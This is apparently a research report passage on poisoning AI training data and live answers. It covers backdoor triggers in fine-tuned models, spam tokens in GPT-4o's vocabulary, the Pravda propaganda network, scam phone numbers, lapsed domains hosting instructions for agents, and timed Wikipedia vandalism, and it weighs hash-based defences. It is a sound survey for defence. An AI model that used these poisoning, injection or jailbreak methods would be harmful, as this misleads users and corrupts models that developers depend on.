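*PermaFrost-Attack* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat much closer to hacked and abandoned websites, in which someone spreads small pieces of poisoned text across many sites and waits for crawlers to collect them. The researchers did not test this route because pretraining was too expensive. Instead, they fine-tuned six already trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on poisoned examples.

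The trigger turned a refusal into compliance with a harmful request in 12% to 24% of cases, but it also turned compliance into refusal in 15% to 27%. In three of the six models, the change to refusal was more common, so the trigger made harmful answers slightly less frequent overall. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that text scattered across websites could plant a reliable backdoor.

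### What the numbers mean for small sources

If the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, developers can't dismiss a source of text because it is tiny. A few hacked sites or revived domains might supply only a millionth of a corpus, which would hardly matter under the old assumption that share is what counts. Graf and colleagues cite the 250-document result to argue that comments are a realistic route, even though they have a low probability of being included. But in their own training runs, most of the preference planted by comment-like text disappeared after instruction tuning.

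Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problems are getting a page they control into the training data and planting something that survives post-training and other defences, rather than the number of documents. This is a fair point about attackers, but developers still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, which is harder than finding a few million.

Dilution does seem to protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

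Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. According to standard theory, a should be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The reason is that a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley, where a small push changes its error very little. In practice, Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. The damage still shrank along with the poison rate, so a few hundred bad documents in a huge corpus should have almost no effect on general quality.

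A trigger rarely or never appears in clean text, so training on clean text does little to make the model unlearn what follows it. A preference for one car maker is different, because all the other text about cars in the corpus can weaken it. This may explain why a small, fixed number of documents can plant a gibberish backdoor, but it doesn't explain why post-training removed the harmful behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak, which also had a trigger.

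The kinds of poison that need the fewest documents may also be the easiest to filter. Zhang and colleagues expect filters to catch some gibberish but think most filters would miss their false claims about products and facts. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed most trigger strings but kept most plain claims. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor is a worrying exception because its most effective version used ordinary-looking text, but it needed far more than 250 documents.

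It is also unclear whether lasting poisoning is easier or harder in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more through post-training in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted less. The largest model in either study had 4 billion parameters, and the largest in Souly and colleagues' study had 13 billion, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Developers also increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, as Olmo 3's did, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

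Only companies that train very large models can easily test this at full scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that these companies deliberately include harmless backdoors in their own training runs, at several poison rates, and check which backdoors remain in the finished model.

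## What has been found in real corpora and models?

In most poisoning experiments, researchers plant the text themselves. Outside these experiments, spam has entered commercial training data by accident, propagandists have published millions of pages apparently meant for language models, and scammers have got false phone numbers into chatbots' answers. The scams seem to work through live web searches, which leave the model unchanged, though news reports tend to call all three poisoning.

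### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in the model's public vocabulary. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reported that only three of the tokens were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling and pornography, and the longest, at ten and a half characters, advertised free Japanese pornographic videos. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older vocabulary, in which the longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycle".

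Nobody at OpenAI had to choose these phrases. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary automatically from a large sample of text. The usual method is byte-pair encoding:

1. Start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in the sample.
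3. Join the most frequent pair and add the result to the vocabulary as a new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is large enough. GPT-4o's has about 200,000 tokens.

In an English sample, "t" and "h" would join early, and then "th" and "e". A long phrase needs many joins, and each pair joined must be more frequent than the other remaining pairs, so the phrase becomes a token only if it appears very often in the sample. Tokenizers usually don't join text across spaces, so most English tokens are a single word or part of one. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole advertising slogan can become one token.

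The vocabulary is therefore good evidence that the sample contained a lot of spam, but it doesn't show the proportion. Spammers often repeat long phrases, so they can dominate a list of the 100 longest tokens without dominating the data, as one reader commented under *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post took the news to mean that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model, which does not follow from the list.

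### How much of the vocabulary is polluted?

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presented the study at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing. This Zhang is a different person from the other two Zhangs cited in this report.

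Six experts with doctorates in fields including Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science labelled the tokens by hand. They called a token polluted if it was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and sorted these tokens into pornography, gambling, unofficial online games, online video and anomalies. Some labels required outside knowledge, such as the fact that a token meaning "green grass" is also the name of well-known pornographic software. The definition is broad enough that the video category includes phrases such as "watch online", which respectable sites also use.

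Hand-labelling was impractical for other models, some of which have more than 28,000 Chinese tokens, so the researchers trained a language model on the experts' labels to classify each token using the top ten Google results. Besides GPT-4o and its relatives, the study covers 23 models, many of which share a vocabulary.

| Models sharing a vocabulary | Pornography or gambling tokens | All polluted tokens | Polluted share of long Chinese tokens |
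|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and others | 678 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 14 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 6 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 17 | 0.17% |
| MiniCPM | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

MiniCPM and Llama 3 have high percentages only because each has about a hundred long Chinese tokens.

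The paper's figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. In the abstract, pornography and gambling make up "more than 23%" of long Chinese tokens, but the detailed counts work out at about 41%. The two percentages may be based on different totals, since the table's percentages imply about 1,660 long Chinese tokens and the text gives more than 3,500. By either figure, GPT-4o's vocabulary had far more of this material than any other in the study. OpenAI kept the vocabulary, and GPT-5 was using it by August 2025.

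### From tokens back to web pages

The researchers also tried to work out how common the spam was in the underlying text. Byte-pair encoding joins frequent pairs first, so tokens near the start of the vocabulary are generally more common than later ones. They modelled the relationship as

F(i) = e^a · i^b,

where F(i) is the frequency of the token at position i, and a and b are constants fitted to a corpus that anyone can inspect. Because frequency falls as i grows, b is negative. The real points scatter around this curve, so the researchers also fitted an upper and a lower limit.

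The researchers tested the method on four open corpora, including C4 and the Pile, an older, mostly English collection. Few Chinese training corpora are open to researchers, so the team mixed Chinese pages from Common Crawl, some of them polluted, into each of the four. They used upper and lower limits fitted to one mixture to predict how often polluted tokens occurred in another. For the Pile and C4, the true frequency fell within the limits at least 96% of the time. For Dolma, another of the four, it fell within limits fitted to the other corpora only 60–69% of the time. The test supports the method but doesn't measure how much spam C4 or the Pile originally contained.

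One method estimated that spam polluted 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. A manual check of the tokens put the true figure at 2.14%, so the method is accurate enough for a rough estimate.

Zhang and colleagues focused on one token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, at position 185,946. They estimated that pages related to the name made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. When they added such pages to the Pile at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name appeared at a similar position, 181,497.

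The paper also states that the name occurred about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". This is hard to reconcile with the method, because "hello" is at position 188,633, close to the name's position, and a curve of this kind should give both almost the same frequency. The 0.5% figure is more plausible, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

### Did the model itself train on the spam?

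Developers do not always build a model's vocabulary from the text they train it on. They usually make the vocabulary early, as MIT Technology Review explained, and may filter out more spam before training. The vocabulary then includes tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text, and the model can behave strangely when a user types one.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain Chinese tokens, and it correctly explained 88.0% of the ordinary ones but only 43.7% of the polluted ones. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96.0% of ordinary tokens and 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older vocabulary, repeated all of them correctly.

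This could mean that OpenAI removed most of the spam before training. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the spam was present in pretraining but absent from the later stages. They found that a model given one polluted token tended to produce related ones, which suggests that the tokens appeared together in its training data. This evidence is suggestive, but they checked their explanation only by looking briefly at one website in mC4, not with a training run.

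The unfamiliar tokens also created a security weakness. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that he had used them to make GPT-4o start answering requests it would normally refuse, although another safety system blocked the answers before they were complete. Nobody seems to have planned this, and the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography* lists the case as unintentional, though software assigned that label.

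### Hacked sites or the spammers' own?

A vocabulary doesn't record which websites its phrases came from. MIT Technology Review suggested that spammers had put the phrases on content farms and sometimes on legitimate websites. Its example was a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that Google had indexed. The page listed a Chinese pornography site whose name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens.

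The page was a search results page, so the spammer probably entered an advertisement as a search term, the trick Wu and colleagues studied, rather than hacking the site. The health institutes' page also shows only that Google had a copy, not that OpenAI did.

The news website from mC4 is better evidence that spam on an otherwise normal site can enter a corpus. Most of its text was ordinary news, but gambling phrases filled the beginning and end, and one appeared 67 times. An intruder could have added the phrases to a real newspaper's pages, or a spammer could have copied news articles to make a gambling site look respectable. The researchers did not investigate which had happened.

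Spammers' own sites could account for most of the spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary. A spam farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 supplied more than a million documents without any apparent hacking, and Chinese gambling sites have the same reason to publish in bulk. Hacked sites probably contributed some of the phrases, since intruders plant such text, but no one has estimated how much.

### The Pravda network

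The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is probably the best-known attempt to reach language models through web pages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, the network had over 190 websites at the time and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

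*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes the network's sites as news aggregators that rely heavily on machine translation and have targeted more than eighty countries and regions. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the sites carry no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

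In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this purpose almost certain. The argument is partly an inference from the network's behaviour, since it publishes enormous amounts of text and appears to make little effort to attract human readers.

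DFRLab's 2026 audit found content in Common Crawl from both the Pravda network and Glassbridge, a set of pro-China news sites, and reported signs that language models had taken in some of it. Nicolo Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, had earlier made a larger count, described in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for pages from 306 domains that DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future had linked to the Pravda network. He found 3,783 documents from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024.

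These totals almost certainly overstate the amount of propaganda. Brandizzi compared the documents with typical propaganda phrases and classed only about 2.68% as hardcore propaganda. If that share was the same every year, roughly 53,000 of the 2024 documents would be in that class. The comparison could have missed subtler material, such as a slanted news report that used none of the phrases.

The languages are another reason for doubt. Ukrainian and Slovak each made up about a third of the documents, and both countries have well-known newspapers called Pravda (*Ukrainska Pravda* in Ukraine). If his list included their domains, much of what he counted was ordinary journalism. Whoever published the 880,000 documents from 2020 was probably not thinking about chatbots either, because ChatGPT did not exist yet.

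Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. He found 21,998 documents from the listed domains in its high-quality part, or 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in its low-quality part. He took this as a sign that subtle propaganda is hard for filters to detect. He may be right, but if some of the documents came from real newspapers, a high rating was reasonable for those documents.

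The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* responded by excluding the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, where they expected Russian law to have suppressed other views. They knew of no earlier language model developers who had done this.

The network's operators built these sites for the purpose rather than hacking existing ones. The documents show that crawlers collect propaganda on a large scale, and crawlers also collected a few pages from Poison Fountain. But the documents aren't evidence of poisoning through hacked or abandoned sites.

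### Has the propaganda changed what chatbots say?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot flagged a claim as disinformation.

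In their own test on 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which a reader could easily take as a reason to believe it.

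Nearly all the references came in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the ones based on obscure Pravda stories. The researchers concluded that the cause was "data voids", topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only the propaganda. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, references to it should have appeared across all types of question.

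This seems to explain the citations well, but it's weaker as an argument against any effect on training. All four chatbots could search the web, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot had just retrieved it. A model that had learned the propaganda in training might repeat a claim without citing anything, or change its wording slightly, as the models in Graf and colleagues' experiments changed their preferences between companies. To detect that, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the pages.

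A data void can also be part of a deliberate campaign. Someone who publishes a false story about an obscure laboratory may be the only person who has written about that laboratory, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose. The study's 416 answers come from just 13 questions, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat NewsGuard's 33% as typical of what users see.

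Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, that researchers had again found chatbots citing such material.

### False phone numbers in live answers

Scammers have had clearer success with AI answers that draw on live web pages than with training data. Aurascape (2025), an AI security company, described what it believed was the first real-world campaign to make AI systems recommend scam phone numbers as the official numbers of airlines. The scammers put the numbers on compromised government and university sites, on popular blogs and in YouTube descriptions.

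ZeroFox, another security company, found PDFs with false customer service numbers on several official domains, including those of Texas A&M University, the University of Maryland and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. Some sites let visitors upload files, so a PDF on a university's domain doesn't always mean the site was hacked.

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published research on scams in which chatbots give customers a scammer's phone number. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that they had detected active attacks involving 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. For example, a customer who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get the number of a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the airline would.

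According to Globes, thousands of new posts appear every day on government sites, university sites and social media. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Companies whose names the scammers used mostly replied that nobody had broken into their systems.

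The scammers' numbers more likely reached chatbots through live search than through training data, although the newspaper's description of scammers contaminating the databases behind search engines and chatbots could be taken to mean training data. A scammer who posts new numbers every day needs them to appear in answers soon, while text in a training corpus may take months or years to reach a released model.

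The same posts could still reach a corpus later. The researchers found that copies on archive.org kept supplying false numbers to AI systems after the original site had deleted them. Common Crawl would also keep the posts if it visited the site before the deletion. Whether a model would then memorise the numbers is unknown. A scam that repeats one number across many sites gives a model more chances to memorise it, but developers' removal of duplicates would reduce those chances.

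### Lapsed domains in search results

Search tools can also lead an AI agent to a domain that nobody owns. In October 2026 the company AIR Security published an investigation called Web Hole, which Antipov (2026) summarised for a Russian security news site in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain has died, but the search engine remembers it"). The investigators ran about 2,000 searches typical of AI assistants and examined about 6,500 sites. They found 36 domains in the results whose registrations had lapsed, so anyone could register them. At least two had names that suggested help with programming.

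The cause is residual trust, as with the image datasets. However, search engines eventually revisit their results, while a published list stays the same.

In Antipov's scenario, Anthropic's agent Claude runs a search and downloads one of the pages, and a language model summarises the page for it. If a new owner had placed instructions on the page, the agent might follow them. An agent that only summarises web pages would at worst give a misleading answer, but one that can run commands might run the attacker's program on the user's computer. AIR Security also found pages that addressed AI agents directly and sites that showed bots different content than they showed human visitors. It had no evidence of mass attacks through the lapsed domains.

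### Is there a confirmed case?

None of these investigations confirms that anyone has deliberately poisoned a commercial model through a hacked or expired site. Confirming this would require evidence that someone altered or took over a site to influence a model, that the developer trained on the altered pages, and that this training changed the model's behaviour.

GPT-4o's vocabulary comes closest to meeting the second requirement, but the spammers wanted search traffic. The Pravda network probably intended to influence models, but its operators used their own sites, and its effect through training is unproven. The phone scammers used other people's sites and changed chatbots' answers, apparently without affecting the training data. The most direct check for expired domains is still Carlini and colleagues' search for tampered images in CC-3M and LAION-400M, which found nothing malicious.

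This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the studies cover only particular campaigns and datasets. A systematic review of incident reports and system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, would provide stronger evidence. Even that could miss a successful attack, since outsiders can look up a suspicious page in Common Crawl but can't check whether a company trained on it, and a backdoor with a secret trigger might never activate in ordinary use. Companies could search their own corpora for pages from known hacked sites, but others would learn the results only if the companies published them.

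## Do hashes and fixed snapshots stop the attack?

The makers of an image dataset can publish a hash of every image next to its URL, as Carlini and colleagues recommended to the maintainers of every dataset they studied. This works well against someone who later buys an expired domain, but it also discards many good images and gives no protection if somebody changed an image before the makers copied it.

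### How the check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Carlini and colleagues suggest SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing any part of the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches an existing file's SHA-256 code.

The check has four steps:

1. The makers download the picture xᵢ from the address urlᵢ and compute its hash, hᵢ = H(xᵢ).
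2. They publish the address, the caption cᵢ and the hash together.
3. A user later downloads xᵢ′ from the same address and computes H(xᵢ′).
4. The user's software keeps the picture if H(xᵢ′) = hᵢ and discards it otherwise.

If a stranger takes over the clock museum's lapsed domain and puts a picture of a teapot at the photograph's address, the teapot's hash won't match the published one, and the user's software will discard the picture. The stranger can't change the published list of hashes, so buying the domain lets them remove a picture from the dataset but not replace it. Users still have to trust the dataset's makers to publish an honest list.

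The hash has to cover the picture itself. LAION-5B's makers released one version with hashes of the text of each address and caption. Those hashes would still match if the server returned a different picture.

By comparing hashes, a user can also tell whether the makers' safety checks still apply to a picture. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, says the makers discarded pictures that scored too high for sexual content. The published list gives a score for how well each caption fits its picture, and the positions of any faces, which the download software blurs. The makers based all of this on their own copies. If a picture changes later, the new one has not gone through the filter for sexual content, it keeps the old picture's caption score, and the software may blur the wrong part of it.

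Storing the pictures in the dataset would make the check unnecessary, because users would never have to visit the museum's old address. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence and cite YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs, as an example. They consider it unrealistic for most web datasets because of the cost, privacy and copyright problems that led makers to publish lists of addresses instead. CommonPool's pictures would fill about 450 terabytes, according to DataComp's download instructions.

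### The cost in lost pictures

Carlini and colleagues obtained the files from the first download of CC-3M, in 2018, and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash as the original, and the other 1.8 million had changed.

A user who kept only pictures whose hashes matched would have ended up with a third of the original dataset. About 0.4 million pictures had gone offline, and the hash check would have removed 1.8 million of the 2.9 million that remained, or 62%.

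Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless. Websites often recompress, crop or resize pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had searched CC-3M for malicious swaps and found none. So as far as anyone knows, a user who turned on the check in 2023 would have lost well over a million harmless pictures and kept out few or no malicious ones.

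An experiment in *DataComp* gives a rough idea of how much such a loss matters. It trained small models on random subsets of a pool of 12.8 million images and tested them on ImageNet, a standard test of identifying the objects in photographs.

| Share of the pool kept | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.2% |
| 75% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 2.3% |

These models were weak to begin with, and they saw the same pictures many times. The loss would matter less to someone starting with billions of pictures. *DataComp* recommends a subset, DataComp-1B, that keeps only 1.4 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures because stricter selection gave better models. But a hash check doesn't remove pictures at random. If one large photography site recompressed all its files, the check would remove every picture from that site.

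Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's creators provided hashes only as an option "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

Hash checks should discard fewer pictures from a newer list, since websites have had less time to alter them. Apparently no one has repeated the CC-3M comparison for a recent dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million of the 128 million pictures in a medium-sized part of CommonPool, about 77%, were still available, but this figure counts every working link, and some of those pictures may have changed.

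By default, the standard download tool, img2dataset, saves a SHA-256 hash of every picture it fetches. CommonPool's list also contains SHA-256 hashes, computed by its makers. Researchers who have already downloaded part of CommonPool with the tool's default settings should be able to compare the two sets of hashes without fetching anything again.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when a picture changes only slightly. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Compressing or resizing the picture hardly affects that pattern. A user can then accept any picture that satisfies

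d(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ k,

where P is the perceptual hash, d is the number of bits in which the two codes differ, and k is a small limit. This should save many of the 1.8 million altered pictures in CC-3M. COYO-700M's makers published perceptual hashes for this reason.

A perceptual hash would probably catch the teapot, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who knew about the check. The check has to accept pictures that differ from the original, so an attacker can look for a harmful picture that it accepts. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered pictures to fool perceptual hashes, and they conclude that switching to one "would not meaningfully prevent" the attack.

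Unrelated pictures can even match by accident. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) describes a search of ImageNet's more than one million pictures for matches under NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash that Apple designed to detect known images of child abuse. The search found two pairs of different images with identical codes. Accidents this rare would hardly affect a training set, but other researchers had already produced matches on purpose, which is a much more serious problem for a security check.

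Perceptual hashes are still useful for finding out why a picture failed the strict check. If 90% of a site's pictures fail the strict check but pass the perceptual one, the site has probably just compressed its files. A developer who kept those pictures would be relying on a guess about the site rather than on the security of the hash.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them?

Six datasets gained SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their makers, although three of these are the lists that make up LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that compares hashes during download, and published backup hashes for datasets where they had the original files or something close to them.

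| Dataset | Hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|
| PubFig and FaceScrub | Cryptographic |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-5B | Added after the warning; accounts differ on the type |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |
| CommonPool | SHA-256 from its release in 2023 |
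| Re-LAION-5B | MD5, computed in early 2023 |

Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256 hashes for LAION-5B, while LAION (2024), the nonprofit that made the dataset, describes MD5 and SHA-1 hashes that it computed in response to their study. The two accounts may describe different files. MD5 and SHA-1 are older functions with known weaknesses. For example, someone who creates two files together can give both the same MD5 hash. But there is no known practical way to create a file that matches the MD5 hash of someone else's photograph. MD5 should therefore still stop the new owner of the museum's domain, though SHA-256 is the safer choice for a new dataset.

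Published hashes help only if the user's software checks the downloaded files against them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub. Only one script for each dataset could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

The img2dataset tool has a similar weakness. The *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, shows that the hash comparison is off by default in version 1.47.0. The page suggests turning it on "if you want to be extra safe" but warns that some rejected pictures are good ones that websites have slightly changed.

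The DataComp paper describes CommonPool's SHA-256 hashes as a safeguard against poisoning. But DataComp's download instructions tell users to run a script based on img2dataset and do not mention comparing hashes. Unless the script compares them automatically, people who follow the instructions get unchecked images.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B to replace LAION-5B, which it had withdrawn in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The new list has about 5.5 billion entries and, as heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* explains, gives the address and hash of each picture but not the picture itself. LAION writes that comparing hashes allows only pictures it has already checked to enter a training set, but this protects only users who make the comparison.

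Dataset users may well check something other than the hash. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sample of 10,000 image-text pairs from a Re-LAION list. The researchers checked that each URL was well formed and that the server responded. A server under new ownership would pass both tests. The risk was small here because they used the images for comparison with generated ones, but the same tests would be inadequate for a training set.

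Hashes have become more common in large image datasets since 2023, but no one seems to have measured how many users turn on hash checking. People who kept LAION-5B images they downloaded before the hashes existed are also unprotected unless they compare those images with the hashes.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that an image has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it can't show whether the image was already poisoned by then.

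*Trainwreck* (2023) studies a case in which this limitation hardly matters. Someone with access to an organisation's stored training pictures secretly alters them to make a model worse. The paper recommends keeping a copy that is guaranteed to be clean and comparing its hashes with those of the training files. An organisation that collected its own pictures can do this, but a dataset maker who collects pictures from the web has only what each server returned on one visit, with no guarantee that it was clean.

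CommonPool shows how large this gap can be. Its makers took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's crawls between 2014 and 2022, but downloaded the pictures between December 2022 and March 2023. If Common Crawl had recorded the museum's caption in 2016 and the domain had changed hands by 2022, they would have downloaded the teapot. They would then have published the teapot's hash with the caption "walnut longcase clock", and the teapot would have passed every later user's hash check.

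Another check might have helped in that case. CommonPool's makers scored how well each caption fitted the picture they had downloaded, and the teapot would probably have scored badly. DataComp-1B includes only pairs with high scores, so it would probably have left the teapot out. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the gap, but *DataComp* lists dead links among the reasons why the makers downloaded only about 16.8 billion of some 40 billion candidate pictures.

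The hashes for LAION-400M are also newer than the dataset, which came out in 2021. The original files no longer existed when Carlini and colleagues studied it, so the hashes must come from a later download. The hashes can reveal changes made after that download, but not those made before it.

LAION-5B had hashes for pictures that should never have been included. LAION computed the hashes in early 2023 and later found that 2,236 entries matched lists of links and pictures connected with suspected child sexual abuse material. Until LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, a hash check would have accepted any of those pictures that were still online and unchanged.

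LAION then used the same hashes to clean the list. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16.2 million hashes of known material, and the Stanford researcher who had reported the problem supplied more. LAION compared them with its own hashes and removed the matches without opening any of the pictures. This worked because specialists had already identified the material. Developers have no comparable list of poisoned pictures, and an attacker could make a new poisoned picture for each dataset.

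### A brief edit in a permanent copy

A snapshot dataset is safe from split-view poisoning, but it keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this by altering a page shortly before the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues studied this problem on Wikipedia. Anyone can edit most of its articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site but regularly publishes copies of all its articles, which developers use for training. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential Google language model from 2018, but Wikipedia is a much smaller part of newer corpora such as Dolma 3.

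If someone vandalises an article and a volunteer restores it ten minutes later, readers will probably never notice. But a snapshot that copies the article during those ten minutes will keep the vandalised text permanently. Later snapshots will contain the restored article, so the damage is limited to models trained on the affected one. A hash of that snapshot would not help, because it would match the vandalised text.

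The researchers found that an outsider could predict roughly when the copying would reach an article. To estimate how long bad edits last, they examined Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022. About a third of the reversals they identified took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot if no other defence had interfered.

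Wikipedia's other defences would almost certainly have interfered. It limits how quickly people can edit and blocks the network addresses of vandals, and Carlini and colleagues say these measures would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. Volunteers would also very likely notice an attempt to alter one article in fifteen. The 6.5% figure is better evidence that a few brief edits could enter a snapshot than that anyone could poison a large part of the encyclopedia.

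The estimate is also indirect. The researchers thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia and see how long the changes lasted, so they identified reversals from words in editors' comments and assumed that each reversal undid the edit immediately before it. That assumption would underestimate how long some vandalism had lasted. They used cautious values where the timing was uncertain, but chose one setting with hindsight, which made the result somewhat more favourable to the attacker.

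The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. Copying a smaller Wikipedia takes less time and varies less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict.

These figures are rougher than the English one. None of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and they had to work out which words editors in each language used for reversing an edit. Their cautious method also gave very low estimates for some small Wikipedias, including the Slovak and Slovenian ones, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that a language is safe. The differences matter because multilingual models often depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do. For example, the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia text, in 104 languages.

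### Changing the order or waiting a day

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make a brief edit less likely to stay in a snapshot. With either one, an attacker's edit would have to last longer than editors normally take to remove it.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could tell when the process would reach a particular one. If editors remove a bad edit after Δ hours and the copying is spread evenly over T hours, the chance that it reaches the article while the edit is there is about Δ/T. The protected share is therefore

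1 − Δ/T.

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, according to the paper, which is close to the 89.6% given by 1 − 2.5/24. This would not slow the process much, since copying English Wikipedia already took nearly a day.

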